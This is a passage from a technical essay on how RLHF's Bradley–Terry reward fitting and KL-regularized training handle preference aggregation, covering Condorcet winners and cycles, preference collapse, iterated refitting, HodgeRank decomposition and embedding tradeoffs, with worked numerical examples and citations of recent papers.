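Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which also changes the shares. Suppose every response is sampled equally often. With one copy each of A, B and C, B's share is a third. If we add two paraphrases of C that labelers find no better or worse than the original, B's share falls to a fifth, and A and C get the same reward. With a third paraphrase, C gets a higher reward than A. Paraphrases of A have the same effect, so adding more versions of A can make A lose the highest reward. Paraphrases of B raise A's reward relative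 to C's.

Halpern and colleagues discuss a remedy from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who proved that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates. The remedy represents responses as points in a space and weights each response by the portion of the space closer to it than to any other response. Ten paraphrases in one region then share the weight that a single response there would have had. With these weights in the likelihood, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards of the other responses.

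The weights replace μ in determining the order of the rewards, which makes the result more stable but doesn't guarantee that C comes first. A still gets the higher reward if B's region covers more than a fifth of the space. The result also depends on how developers measure the distance between responses, including whether a long answer with a mistake counts as close to the same answer without it.

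## What KL regularization changes

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the five labelers' votes gives A every time. Most practical training methods include the penalty, which leaves some probability on C. But it pulls the policy toward a model trained before anyone compared the responses, so it doesn't systematically favor C over A. It can also lower the probability of a Condorcet winner that has the highest reward.

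### The regularized policy

The trained policy maximizes E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The solution is a distribution π* in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/τ):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the maximum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = τ · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

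E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that the formula assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the true maximum. Direct preference optimization has the same solution when it can set each response's probability freely.

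For any two responses, Z cancels:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / τ)

With KL regularization, the optimal policy's odds of producing one response rather than another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap. A response that the reference policy never produces therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. For this reason, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) considers only policies that can produce exactly the same responses as the reference policy.

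### The five labelers' policy

The fitted rewards are 1.55 for A, 1.24 for C and 0 for B. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often, the formula gives these probabilities:

| τ | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| **0.5** | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| **0.1** | 95% | 5% | about 2 in 10 million |

A remains the most likely answer at every value of τ. A larger τ makes the error milder. At τ = 1, the policy produces A only 1.36 times as often as C, but it also produces B, the answer with the careless mistake, 11% of the time.

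C becomes more likely than A only if the reference policy already produces C more than exp((r(A) − r(C))/τ) times as often as A. That factor is 1.36 at τ = 1 and 21 at τ = 0.1. If the reference policy produces C twice as often as A, C leads when τ is above 0.44 and A leads when it is below. C leads at the higher values of τ because the reference policy happens to favor it, and a reference policy that favored A would have widened A's lead.

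### A Condorcet winner with the highest reward can stay rare

Suppose labelers prefer X to Y by 60–40, X to Z by 90–10, and Y to Z by 6 to 1. These win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with exp(r) equal to 9 for X, 6 for Y and 1 for Z. X is the Condorcet winner and gets the highest fitted reward.

With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the trained policy produces X 56% of the time. If the reference policy instead produces X 5% of the time, Y 60% and Z 35%, the numerators become 0.45, 3.6 and 0.35, so the trained policy produces X only 10% of the time and Y 82%. The reward model has no error in this example, so collecting more comparisons would not change the result.

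Lowering τ helps in this case, because X overtakes Y when τ falls below about 0.16 and reaches 83% at τ = 0.1. The same change in the five-labeler example raises A from 51% to 95%. A small τ therefore helps when the rewards rank the responses in the same order as majorities do, and otherwise does harm.

Real reference policies can be much more lopsided than 5% against 60%. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from Meta's language model Llama-2-7B and computed how the reference policy divided its probability between the two. The split was usually close to 0–100, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were far more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short units of text a model generates one at a time, so it tends to shrink exponentially with length.

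This affects individual strings more than kinds of answer. If every wording of an answer has the same reward, the formula applies to the answer as a whole, using the sum of its wordings' reference probabilities. A long answer with many wordings may be common even though each wording is very rare.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. When the reference policy puts almost all its probability on one of two responses, the trained policy does too, and the minority's preference nearly disappears. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not prevent this. Liu and colleagues use the term more generally for a policy that settles on a single response. A small τ also produces such a policy, and they note that τ is typically small in practice.

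Expected reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with two responses, where labelers prefer the first 51% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy gives the first response every time. With the penalty and a uniform reference policy, it gives the first response 51% of the time at τ = 1, 60% at τ = 0.1 and 98% at τ = 0.01.

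*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the KL coefficient τ sets both the weight of the reference policy and how sharply the policy favors the majority. A developer therefore can't get both a strong reward signal and a diverse policy by adjusting τ alone. Losing diversity also hurts when a model makes several attempts at a hard problem, because it may repeat the same failing approach each time.

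At τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, the policy's odds of producing y rather than y′ are exp(r(y) − r(y′)). Under the fitted Bradley–Terry model, these are also the odds that a labeler prefers y to y′. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. The policy matches the preferences predicted by the reward model, which can differ from the labelers' actual preferences. In the five-labeler example, the policy at τ = 1 favors A over C by 57.6 to 42.4, while the labelers favor C by 60 to 40. Matching also implies that a response's probability should equal the share of labelers who would pick it from the full set. The policy gives 51% to A, 38% to C and 11% to B, but 40% of the labelers rank A first, 60% rank C first and none rank B first.

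A language model's reference policy can't be uniform, because nearly all possible strings are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues instead replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability widely, which has the same solution as a uniform reference policy at τ = 1. With this term, a small model, OPT-1.3B, produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They then applied the new term only to text whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and kept the KL penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the average divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. This test measures only agreement with the reward model, so a policy that closely matched a reward that puts A first would score well.

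A policy can have the right amount of variety and still favor the wrong response. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two independent samples are the same. It notes that the regularized optimum may or may not be more concentrated than human responses, depending on the reward, the reference policy and the human distribution used for comparison. The chance is 52% for the five labelers' first choices. For the trained policy, it is 42% at τ = 1, 51% at τ = 0.5 and 91% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.5 the policy is about as varied as the labelers, but it gives A 63% of the time and C 34%, nearly the reverse of the labelers' first choices.

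*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each response's reward by its current probability, so that the policy produces responses in proportion to their rewards and no longer needs the KL term to prevent collapse. Bradley–Terry rewards are poorly suited to this method because they have no natural zero. Rewards of 1.55, 1.24 and 0 give probabilities of 56%, 44% and 0%. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry fit unchanged but makes the three probabilities nearly equal. A has the highest probability in both cases.

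### Drawing new comparisons from the trained policy

Developers often repeat the process, collecting new comparisons from the trained model and refitting the rewards. In the five-labeler example, B's share of the policy's outputs is 11% after one round at τ = 1, and A gets a higher reward than C only when that share is above 20%. If all the new comparisons come from the trained policy, the refitted rewards are 1.70 for C, 1.51 for A and 0 for B, so C, the Condorcet winner, now ranks first.

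The results of later rounds depend on where training restarts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a procedure in which every round restarts from the same fine-tuned model. If the original uniform policy remains the reference in every round, the second policy gives C 50% of the time, A 41% and B 9%. Over further rounds, C's share settles just under 48%. It never rises much higher because each round starts again from the original policy.

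If the latest policy becomes the new reference instead, the gains accumulate. A is still ahead after the second round, 52% to 46%, because the first round's error is now part of the reference. C takes the lead in the third round with 56%, and its share keeps growing after that.

The repair can fail if the developers pool the new comparisons with an equal number of old ones, because A and C then get almost identical rewards. It can also fail if τ is very small, because labelers then get almost no chance to choose C over A. At τ = 0.1, about 9% of the new pairs still compare A with C, and refitting on them with the original reference policy gives C 98% of the probability. At τ = 0.01, the first round leaves C with a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion, so nearly every new pair would compare A with itself.

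The repair can also fail at τ = 1 when the reference policy often makes the mistake in B. Suppose it produces B 66.6% of the time, C 19.2% and A 14.2%, and the first comparisons sample the three equally. The rewards are 1.55 for A, 1.24 for C and 0 for B, as before. Training on them raises the shares of A and C just enough that the policy produces all three responses equally often, so comparisons drawn from it give the same rewards again. If each round restarts from the same reference policy, A has the highest reward in every round, and small departures from equal shares shrink away over the rounds. C is still the Condorcet winner throughout, and the majorities contain no cycle.

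A related process does have a general guarantee. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) describe an urn of balls, each labeled with one option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and relabels the less preferred one to match the other. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label. They prove that, with enough balls and few random relabelings, the long-run distribution of winners comes close to a maximal lottery, whatever the urn's initial contents. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head comparison. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on it. The random labels are needed because one option would otherwise eventually take over the urn permanently.

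The urn uses the same average win rate that leads RLHF to choose A. Ignoring the random labels, an option's share grows on average when its average win rate W against the current contents is above 50% and shrinks when it is below. With equal shares, W is 63.3% for A and 56.7% for C, so at first both grow and A grows faster. B's share falls, which lowers A's W, and A starts to shrink once B has less than a fifth of C's share. C keeps growing because a Condorcet winner's W is above 50% whatever else is in the urn.

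That last step does not carry over to Bradley–Terry refitting, even when each policy becomes the next reference. The rewards are in the same order as W, but a response gains probability only if its exp(r/τ) is above the policy's average, which a W above 50% doesn't guarantee. Suppose 51% of labelers rank C over A over B, 49% rank A over B over C, and the current policy produces A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. C's W is 50.9%, so its share would grow in an urn with these proportions. The fitted rewards are 2.70 for A, 0.84 for C and 0 for B, and they average 0.90 under the current policy. C's reward is below that average, so its probability falls at every value of τ, from 10% to about 4% at τ = 1. C may recover in later rounds as B disappears, but Brandl and Brandt's proof does not show that it will.

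## Cyclic majorities: why no reward fits them and what Bradley–Terry fitting returns

For the five labelers, a reward that orders the responses as majorities do exists, and Bradley–Terry fitting passes over it. If one labeler has a change of mind, no such reward exists. Suppose one of the three labelers who rank C over A over B moves B from last place to first. Two labelers now rank A over B over C, two rank C over A over B, and one ranks B over C over A. Four of the five prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, and there is no Condorcet winner. (The change is easier to picture in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' version, where the responses are colors and one labeler's favorite changes from blue to green.)

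### When a reward can match every majority

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, a reward can order the responses as majorities do if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward because each response in it would need a higher reward than the next, so the first would need a higher reward than itself.

If the majority preferences contain no cycle, some reward agrees with all of them. To construct it, we start from any response and repeatedly move to one that beats the current response. We can never return to an earlier response, because that would complete a cycle, so with finitely many responses we must stop at one that no other response beats. With no ties, this is the Condorcet winner. We give it the highest reward, set it aside, and repeat the procedure with the remaining responses. Each response beats all those set aside after it,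 so the rewards agree with every majority. For the original five labelers, the procedure sets aside C, then A, then B.

The result covers every method that gives each response a single number, whatever formula connects the numbers to choices. It applies to one profile at a time, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns ranking methods over all profiles.

Any cycle of more than three responses includes three that form a cycle themselves. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on, until the last response beats y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, then y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, leaving out y₂ gives a cycle that is one response shorter. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three. A developer therefore only has to check triples to find out whether any reward can match the majorities. Four responses have 4 triples, and nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at once,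 have 84.

This shortcut works only if no pair is tied. Suppose four labelers rank the responses W > X > Y > Z, X > Y > Z > W, Y > Z > W > X, and Z > W > X > Y. W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats W, each by three votes to one. But W ties with Y and X ties with Z, so no three responses form a cycle. The theorem still holds with ties if the reward only has to match strict majorities. The walk then ends at a response that may tie with others but loses to none, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

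### The stricter condition behind the Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry formula requires more than an ordering of the responses. It sets the log-odds that a labeler prefers y to y′ equal to r(y) − r(y′). If we add these log-odds around any loop of responses, each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum must be zero.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this loop condition is also sufficient, provided that comparisons link all the responses and no comparison is unanimous. One can construct the rewards by setting one response's reward to zero and giving every other response the sum of the log-odds along a path of comparisons from it to the zero-reward response. The loop condition guarantees that every path gives the same sum.

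Majorities without a cycle can also violate this condition. Suppose two of five labelers rank A > B > C, and the other three rank A > C > B, B > C > A and C > B > A, respectively. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, all by 60–40. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C match the order of all three majorities. But the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A are 0.41, 0.41 and −0.41, which sum to 0.41 instead of zero. If A beats B and B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula requires A to beat C at 2.25 to 1, a win rate of 69% instead of 60%.

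Fitting Bradley–Terry to these labelers' preferences gives rewards of 0.54 for A, 0.27 for B and 0 for C. These rewards predict the wrong win rates but put A, B and C in the right order. Fitting can reverse a majority only if the preferences violate the loop condition, but a violation doesn't always cause a reversal.

Log-odds can fail to cancel because labelers disagree. They can also fail to cancel when all labelers value the responses alike but notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model of this second case, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference in true reward multiplied by an attention factor for that pair. The loop condition still holds if the factor is the same for every pair, since it then only rescales the rewards, but it generally fails if the factor varies.

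In Xing's example, three responses, here called X, Y and Z, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The gap between Y and Z is easy to notice, while the larger gap between X and Z is hard to notice. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for X over Y, 0.4 for X over Z and 2.0 for Y over Z. X wins 60% of the votes against each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner as well as the best response. Y wins 40% against X and 88% against Z. Its average of 64% is higher than X's 60%, so Bradley–Terry fitting ranks Y first. More comparisons would not help, because every majority is already correct.

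### Four kinds of preference profile

Liu and colleagues sort profiles by whether the majorities contain a cycle, whether the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and whether there is a Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, four combinations are possible. The table's last column describes the response unregularized RLHF selects.

| Majorities | Follow Bradley–Terry? | Example | Response selected |
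|---|---|---|---|
| **No cycle** | Yes | X, Y and Z with odds fixed by rewards | The Condorcet winner |
| **No cycle** | No | The original five labelers | Possibly not the Condorcet winner |
| **Cycle, with a Condorcet winner** | No | Four responses, described below | Possibly not the Condorcet winner |
| **Cycle, without a Condorcet winner** | No | The five labelers after one changes their ranking | One that loses to some other response |

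Liu and colleagues' four-response example is of the third kind. Response y₁ beats y₂ by 51–49, y₂ beats y₃ by 51–49, and y₃ beats y₁ by 54–46. A fourth response, y₄, beats y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 53–47, 52–48 and 51–49 respectively. No reward can match all six majorities, because the first three form a cycle. The fitted rewards are about 0.12 for y₄, 0.08 for y₃, 0.04 for y₂ and 0 for y₁. They reverse two majorities in the cycle but still rank the Condorcet winner, y₄, first.

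In other profiles of this kind, the Condorcet winner does not get the highest reward. Take the cyclic version of the five-labeler profile and add a response W. Suppose 52% of labelers prefer W to A, B and C, and the other 48% prefer all three to W. Within each group, preferences among A, B and C split as they do among the five labelers. W is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 52%. A wins 48% of the votes against W, 80% against B and 40% against C, for an average of 56%, so A gets the highest reward.

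Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, the responses in any profile divide into a unique sequence of groups. Each group is either a single response or a set of responses connected by one cycle, and every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. A profile has a Condorcet winner exactly when its first group contains a single response. A reward could at least rank the groups correctly by scoring every response in an earlier group above every response in a later one.

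Bradley–Terry fitting can give the highest reward to a response that loses to every response in a majority cycle. Suppose 55% of labelers rank three versions of C above A, and A above B. The other 45% rank A above B, and B above the three versions of C. Within each group, labelers split equally among the rankings C₁ > C₂ > C₃, C₂ > C₃ > C₁ and C₃ > C₁ > C₂, so the versions of C form a cycle. Each of them beats A by 55–45, but A's average win rate is 58.75% and theirs is 52.5%. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by average win rate, so RLHF selects A.

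### Equal rewards for a symmetric cycle

Suppose a population divides equally among the three rankings in the cycle described earlier, with A, B and C in place of X, Y and Z. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Every response has an average win rate of 50%, so Bradley–Terry fitting gives all three the same reward.

Equal rewards predict an even split for every pair, so the average negative log-likelihood per comparison, which fitting minimizes, is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that predicted the two-thirds majorities exactly would reach 0.637. Labelers who are indifferent among the three responses would produce the same equal rewards, and collecting more data would not make the rewards for the two populations differ.

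Since the rewards are equal, exp(r/τ) is the same for every response, so the KL-regularized policy is identical to the reference policy for any τ. If the reference policy produces A 80% of the time, so does the trained policy. The labelers' comparisons on this prompt do not change the model's behavior, even though every labeler had a definite ranking.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, treat equal rewards as desirable. They propose that two responses should be equally likely whenever swapping them produces an equivalent preference profile, and prove that RLHF meets this requirement. Each response in the symmetric cycle therefore has a probability of one third. They convert rewards directly into probabilities, which corresponds to a uniform reference policy at τ = 1. With a non-uniform reference policy, the regularized policy generally doesn't meet the requirement.

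They also give a starker case with only three comparisons, one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. No two votes disagree about the same pair, yet the fitted rewards are still equal. The loss is again 0.693, although a model that predicts each pair separately could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Such data can occur when different labelers judge different pairs, or when a single labeler is inconsistent.

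### How noise breaks the tie

Rewards fitted to a finite number of comparisons from a symmetric cycle are almost never exactly equal. Suppose labelers compare each pair 300 times. A beats B 200 times on average, but the count typically differs from that by about eight by chance. If A beats B 206 times and the other two pairs split exactly 200–100, the fitted rewards are 0.053 for A, 0.027 for C and 0 for B.

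Those six votes out of 900 comparisons have little effect when τ is large but a large effect when τ is small. With a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives A 43% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 93% at τ = 0.01. A different sample of labelers from the same population could just as easily have favored B or C, so the model's strong preference for A would be due to chance in which labelers were sampled.

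More data narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. With 100 times as many comparisons, an equally lucky sample gives a gap one tenth as large, and the policy at τ = 0.01 produces A 43% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.001 brings that back to 93%. Without any KL penalty, the policy always produces whichever response happens to have the highest fitted reward.

### Reversing two majorities in an uneven cycle

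When the majorities in a cycle are unequal, the fitted rewards usually differ even without noise. After one of the five labelers moves B to first place, the average win rates are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. Bradley–Terry fitting chooses rewards whose predicted win rates match these averages, which gives 0.54 for A, 0.27 for C and 0 for B.

If A's majority over B were 90% instead of 80%, with the other two majorities still at 60%, the average win rates would be 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. The fitted reward for C would then be halfway between the other two, and the gap t on either side would satisfy σ(t) + σ(2t) = 1.3. This gives t ≈ 0.417, so with B's reward set to 0, C's is 0.42 and A's is 0.83.

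| | Share, five labelers | Predicted | Share, 90% majority | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 80% | 63.3% | 90% | 69.7% |
| **B over C** | 60% | 43.3% | 60% | 39.7% |
| **C over A** | 60% | 43.3% | 60% | 39.7% |

In both cases, the fitted order is A, C, B, which reverses two of the three majorities. Any order has to reverse at least one, but A, B, C would reverse only C's majority over A. Fitting doesn't minimize the number of reversals, though in some cycles it reverses only one. For example, if A beats B with 75% of the votes, B beats C with 70% and C beats A with 55%, the fitted order is A, B, C.

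The 90% example requires some labelers to be inconsistent or different groups of people to judge different pairs. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so if the same labelers judge every pair and each has a consistent ranking, the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. Here they add up to 210%. The version with 80% reaches the limit exactly. For the same reason, the win rates in a symmetric cycle of three can be at most two thirds among consistent labelers.

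A better fitting rule wouldn't solve this problem, because when preferences form a cycle, a policy that always gives the same response loses to some other response by majority. With the five labelers, RLHF selects A, although three of them prefer C. If it selected C, three would prefer B, and if it selected B, four would prefer A. A policy that mixes several responses can avoid losing to any single one on average, and some of the training methods discussed later use this idea.

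### Splitting log-odds into a reward part and a cyclic part

The loop condition also gives a way to measure how much of the labelers' preferences a reward can express. The method splits the log-odds for every pair into a difference between two rewards and a remainder. Jiang and colleagues introduced this decomposition to statistical ranking in 2011, and it is known as HodgeRank, after the Hodge decomposition. Xing applies it to the data used in reward learning.

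The observed log-odds split into a reward part and a cyclic part. The reward part consists of the reward differences that best fit the log-odds by least squares, with each pair weighted by how often labelers compare it. If labelers compare every pair equally often, a response's reward is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting itself as zero. The cyclic part is the remainder. Its weighted sum over a response's opponents is always zero, so it never favors one response overall.

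With three responses, if we go around the loop in one direction, the cyclic part is the same on all three pairs and equals a third of the sum of their log-odds. For the five labelers with cyclic majorities, that sum is 2.20.

| | Log-odds | Reward part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 1.39 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| **B over C** | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |
| **C over A** | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.73 |

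The reward part reverses a majority when the cyclic part for that pair is larger than the log-odds, as happens here with B's majority over C and C's majority over A.

A cyclic part can exist without a Condorcet cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60–40, the cyclic part is 0.14. This is smaller than each pair's log-odds of 0.41, so the reward part preserves all three majorities.

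The original five labelers also have no Condorcet cycle, but their cyclic part is large. Their unanimous preference for A over B has infinite log-odds, so Xing uses a standard adjustment that adds half a vote to each side, turning 5–0 into 5.5–0.5 and 3–2 into 3.5–2.5. The log-odds are then 2.40 for A over B and 0.34 for C over each of A and B. The cyclic part is 0.80, which is larger than the 0.34 in C's favor against A, so the reward part puts A ahead of C by 0.46.

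Xing proves that Bradley–Terry fitting gives nearly the same rewards as least squares on log-odds when all win rates are close to 50%. The loss that even the best reward can't avoid is then about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. This estimate gives 0.060 nats per comparison for the symmetric cycle, where the exact value is 0.057, and 0.067 for the five labelers with cyclic majorities, where the exact value is 0.060.

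Bradley–Terry fitting and HodgeRank can rank responses differently when some win rates are far from 50%. Suppose Y beats X with 70% of the votes and Z with 65%, while X beats Z with 95%. Y is the Condorcet winner. Bradley–Terry fitting ranks Y first because its average win rate is 67.5%, against 62.5% for X. HodgeRank ranks X first because its 95% win rate over Z has very large log-odds. HodgeRank's decomposition is better suited to diagnosing a mismatch than to choosing the response.

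### When the reward model can't tell responses apart

So far, each response has had its own reward. In practice, a language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a final layer converts the embedding into a reward. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how the choice of embedding affects the loss caused by cycles.

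They start from the excess loss, which is the average KL divergence between true and predicted win rates that fitting minimizes. They then define a blurred win rate for each pair, which is the average of the true win rates over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from it. The excess loss splits exactly into two KL divergences, each averaged over pairs:

- The embedding loss, between the true win rates and the blurred ones, measures the information that the embedding discards.
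- The agreement cost, between the blurred win rates and those predicted from the rewards, measures how far the remaining preferences are from any set of rewards.

The split is exact because the rewards depend only on the embedding, so averaging the true win rates over pairs with the same embeddings doesn't change the predictions' score.

One example is the symmetric cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Suppose the embedding can't tell A from C. A wins two thirds of the votes against B and C wins one third, so the blurred win rate against B is one half. The blurred win rate between A and C is also one half. Equal rewards match these rates exactly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the excess loss is embedding loss. If the embedding distinguishes all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but no reward can match the cycle, so all the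 excess loss is agreement cost.

Both embeddings give the same total, 0.057 nats for a pair of different responses. In Dong and colleagues' formulas, the total is 0.038 nats because they draw the two responses independently, so a third of the pairs contain the same response twice.

### A lower bound from cycle sums

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agreement cost. For any three responses, they define the cycle sum as the total of the blurred log-odds around the loop. Reward differences cancel around a loop, so the errors on the three pairs must add up to the cycle sum. Three numbers that add up to S have squares totaling at least S²/3, so the errors can't all be small. A quadratic lower bound on the KL divergence converts the squared errors into loss, and averaging over triples gives

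agreement cost ≥ (1/18) · E[κ · S²]

The average is over three responses drawn independently from the sampling distribution. The weight κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three blurred win rates p, so triples that include a nearly unanimous pair contribute less. For the symmetric cycle, S is 3 · log 2, or about 2.08, and the bound is 0.012. The actual value is 0.038, so the bound is valid but loose.

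The theorem covers only rewards whose predicted win rates are no further from 50% than the blurred win rates. If a pair splits 60–40, the predicted win rate must lie between 40% and 60%. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, but Bradley–Terry fitting can violate it. For the original five labelers, it predicts that C gets 77.6% of the votes against B, while the true share is 60%.

Refining the embedding, so that it distinguishes everything the old one did and possibly more, can't increase the mean squared difference between true and blurred win rates. The embedding loss is at least twice this difference. Refining can also reveal cycles that blurring had hidden. A cyclic triple whose majorities all exceed 50% by at least 2δ still looks like a cycle with margin δ, unless blurring moves one of its win rates by more than δ. Dong and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the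 frequency of visible cycles, and the bound never falls as the embedding becomes finer. They conclude that reward models involve a tradeoff and that the best embedding size depends on the dataset.

The decomposition supports the weaker conclusion that refining an embedding can't increase the total excess loss, provided the reward can be any function of the embedding and fitting finds the best one. Any reward that a coarse embedding allows is also available with a refinement of it, since the final layer can ignore the extra distinctions. Refinement can therefore only move loss from one term to the other or reduce it, so the excess loss that cycles cause with the finest embedding is a minimum for all coarser ones. The sum of the two lower bounds has no intermediate optimum either. When the squared difference falls, the bound on the agreement cost rises by at least 12 times as much as the bound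 on the embedding loss falls, so the sum is highest for the finest embedding.

The paper extends the decomposition to direct preference optimization (DPO), where the implicit reward is a multiple of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Its DPO theorem multiplies the mean squared difference by 8, which is too large; the factor should be 2. For example, if the true win rate is 60% and the blurred win rate is 50%, the divergence is 0.020, which equals two times the squared difference, whereas eight times is 0.080.

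### Experiments on jokes, sushi and dialogue

Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic preferences and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences by comparing each person's ratings. Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of language models' answers in multi-turn conversations. The researchers embedded the jokes, sushi types and answers with pretrained sentence encoders, grouped items that had the same representation at a given embedding dimension, and fitted one Bradley–Terry reward to each group. They also ran a version with the implicit rewards of DPO.

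The paper reports its results as curves, not numerical values. In the synthetic, Jester and Sushi data, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension grew, with both RLHF and DPO rewards. MT-Bench showed the same pattern. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, which the paper takes as support for the tradeoff.

If each larger embedding refines the smaller ones, as in the synthetic experiment, the best attainable total can't rise with dimension, so any rise must come from the fitting procedure or the choice of rewards. The RLHF rewards were fitted by gradient descent, which may stop short of the optimum. The DPO policy was kept fixed and its implicit rewards were averaged within each group, so they were not refitted for each dimension. The experiments therefore don't show that a richer representation makes the best attainable reward model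 worse.

A rising agreement cost also doesn't show that the datasets contain Condorcet cycles, because any violation of the loop condition adds to it. The majorities of the original five labelers contain no cycle, yet the average divergence of 0.111 found earlier for them is all agreement cost when the embedding distinguishes the three responses.

### Updating the embedding, the reward and the policy together

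Developers usually train the embedding and the final layer together, and may then use the resulting policy to generate new responses for comparison. Dong and colleagues ask whether repeating this process reduces the two sources of loss. In their model, the latest policy generates the new responses for comparison and becomes the next reference.

With the embedding held fixed, the change in the mean squared difference over a round equals a covariance, which is positive if the pairs that the embedding blurs most tend to become more common under the reward. The change in the frequency of cycles has the same form, with triples in place of pairs. Fitting the reward doesn't control the sign of either covariance, so both the mean squared difference and the frequency of cycles can grow. In a synthetic experiment with ten rounds, the total excess loss and the embedding loss both increased, while the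 agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

The process can stop only when every response the policy still produces has the same reward. Dong and colleagues call such an endpoint degenerate because the reward no longer ranks the responses. The endpoint isn't necessarily bad, since the policy may always give the Condorcet winner. The original five labelers' policy moves toward that outcome when each policy becomes the next reference at τ = 1.

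With a symmetric cycle, the process may never settle. Equal shares of A, B and C stay equal because their rewards are equal. But if B's share rises slightly, A's reward rises because A beats B, and A's share grows. C beats A, so C's share grows next, and then B's again. At τ = 1, a calculation for small departures gives a cycle of about 17 rounds, with the shares moving about 7% further from equality each round. If every round instead restarts from the original uniform policy, the departure shrinks to about 38% of its previous size each round, and the policy returns to equal shares.

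## How often preference data produce either failure

How often RLHF passes over a Condorcet winner, and how often majorities form a cycle, depends on how labelers disagree. Few datasets record many people's preferences over the same responses, so the oldest estimates of both rates come from probability calculations based on an assumed distribution over preference profiles.

### Random rankings of three responses

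Three responses can be ranked in six ways. One simple assumption is that every division of the population among these six rankings is equally likely. Liu and colleagues simulated such divisions and found cyclic majorities in about 6% of them. The exact figure for a large population is 1/16. In another 1/12, a Condorcet winner exists but a different response has a higher average win rate, so RLHF with equal sampling misses the Condorcet winner.

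Under the other common assumption, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, each labeler independently picks one of the six rankings at random. The table gives the results under both assumptions for large populations, with RLHF trained without a KL penalty.

| | Majorities form a cycle | RLHF misses the Condorcet winner | RLHF selects the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All divisions equally likely** | 6.3% | 8.3% | 85.4% |
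| **Impartial culture** | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |

Theorists such as William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley have calculated such frequencies for elections, and they usually report misses as a share of the profiles that have a Condorcet winner. By that measure, Borda's rule misses the Condorcet winner 8.9% of the time under the first assumption and 9.9% under the second.

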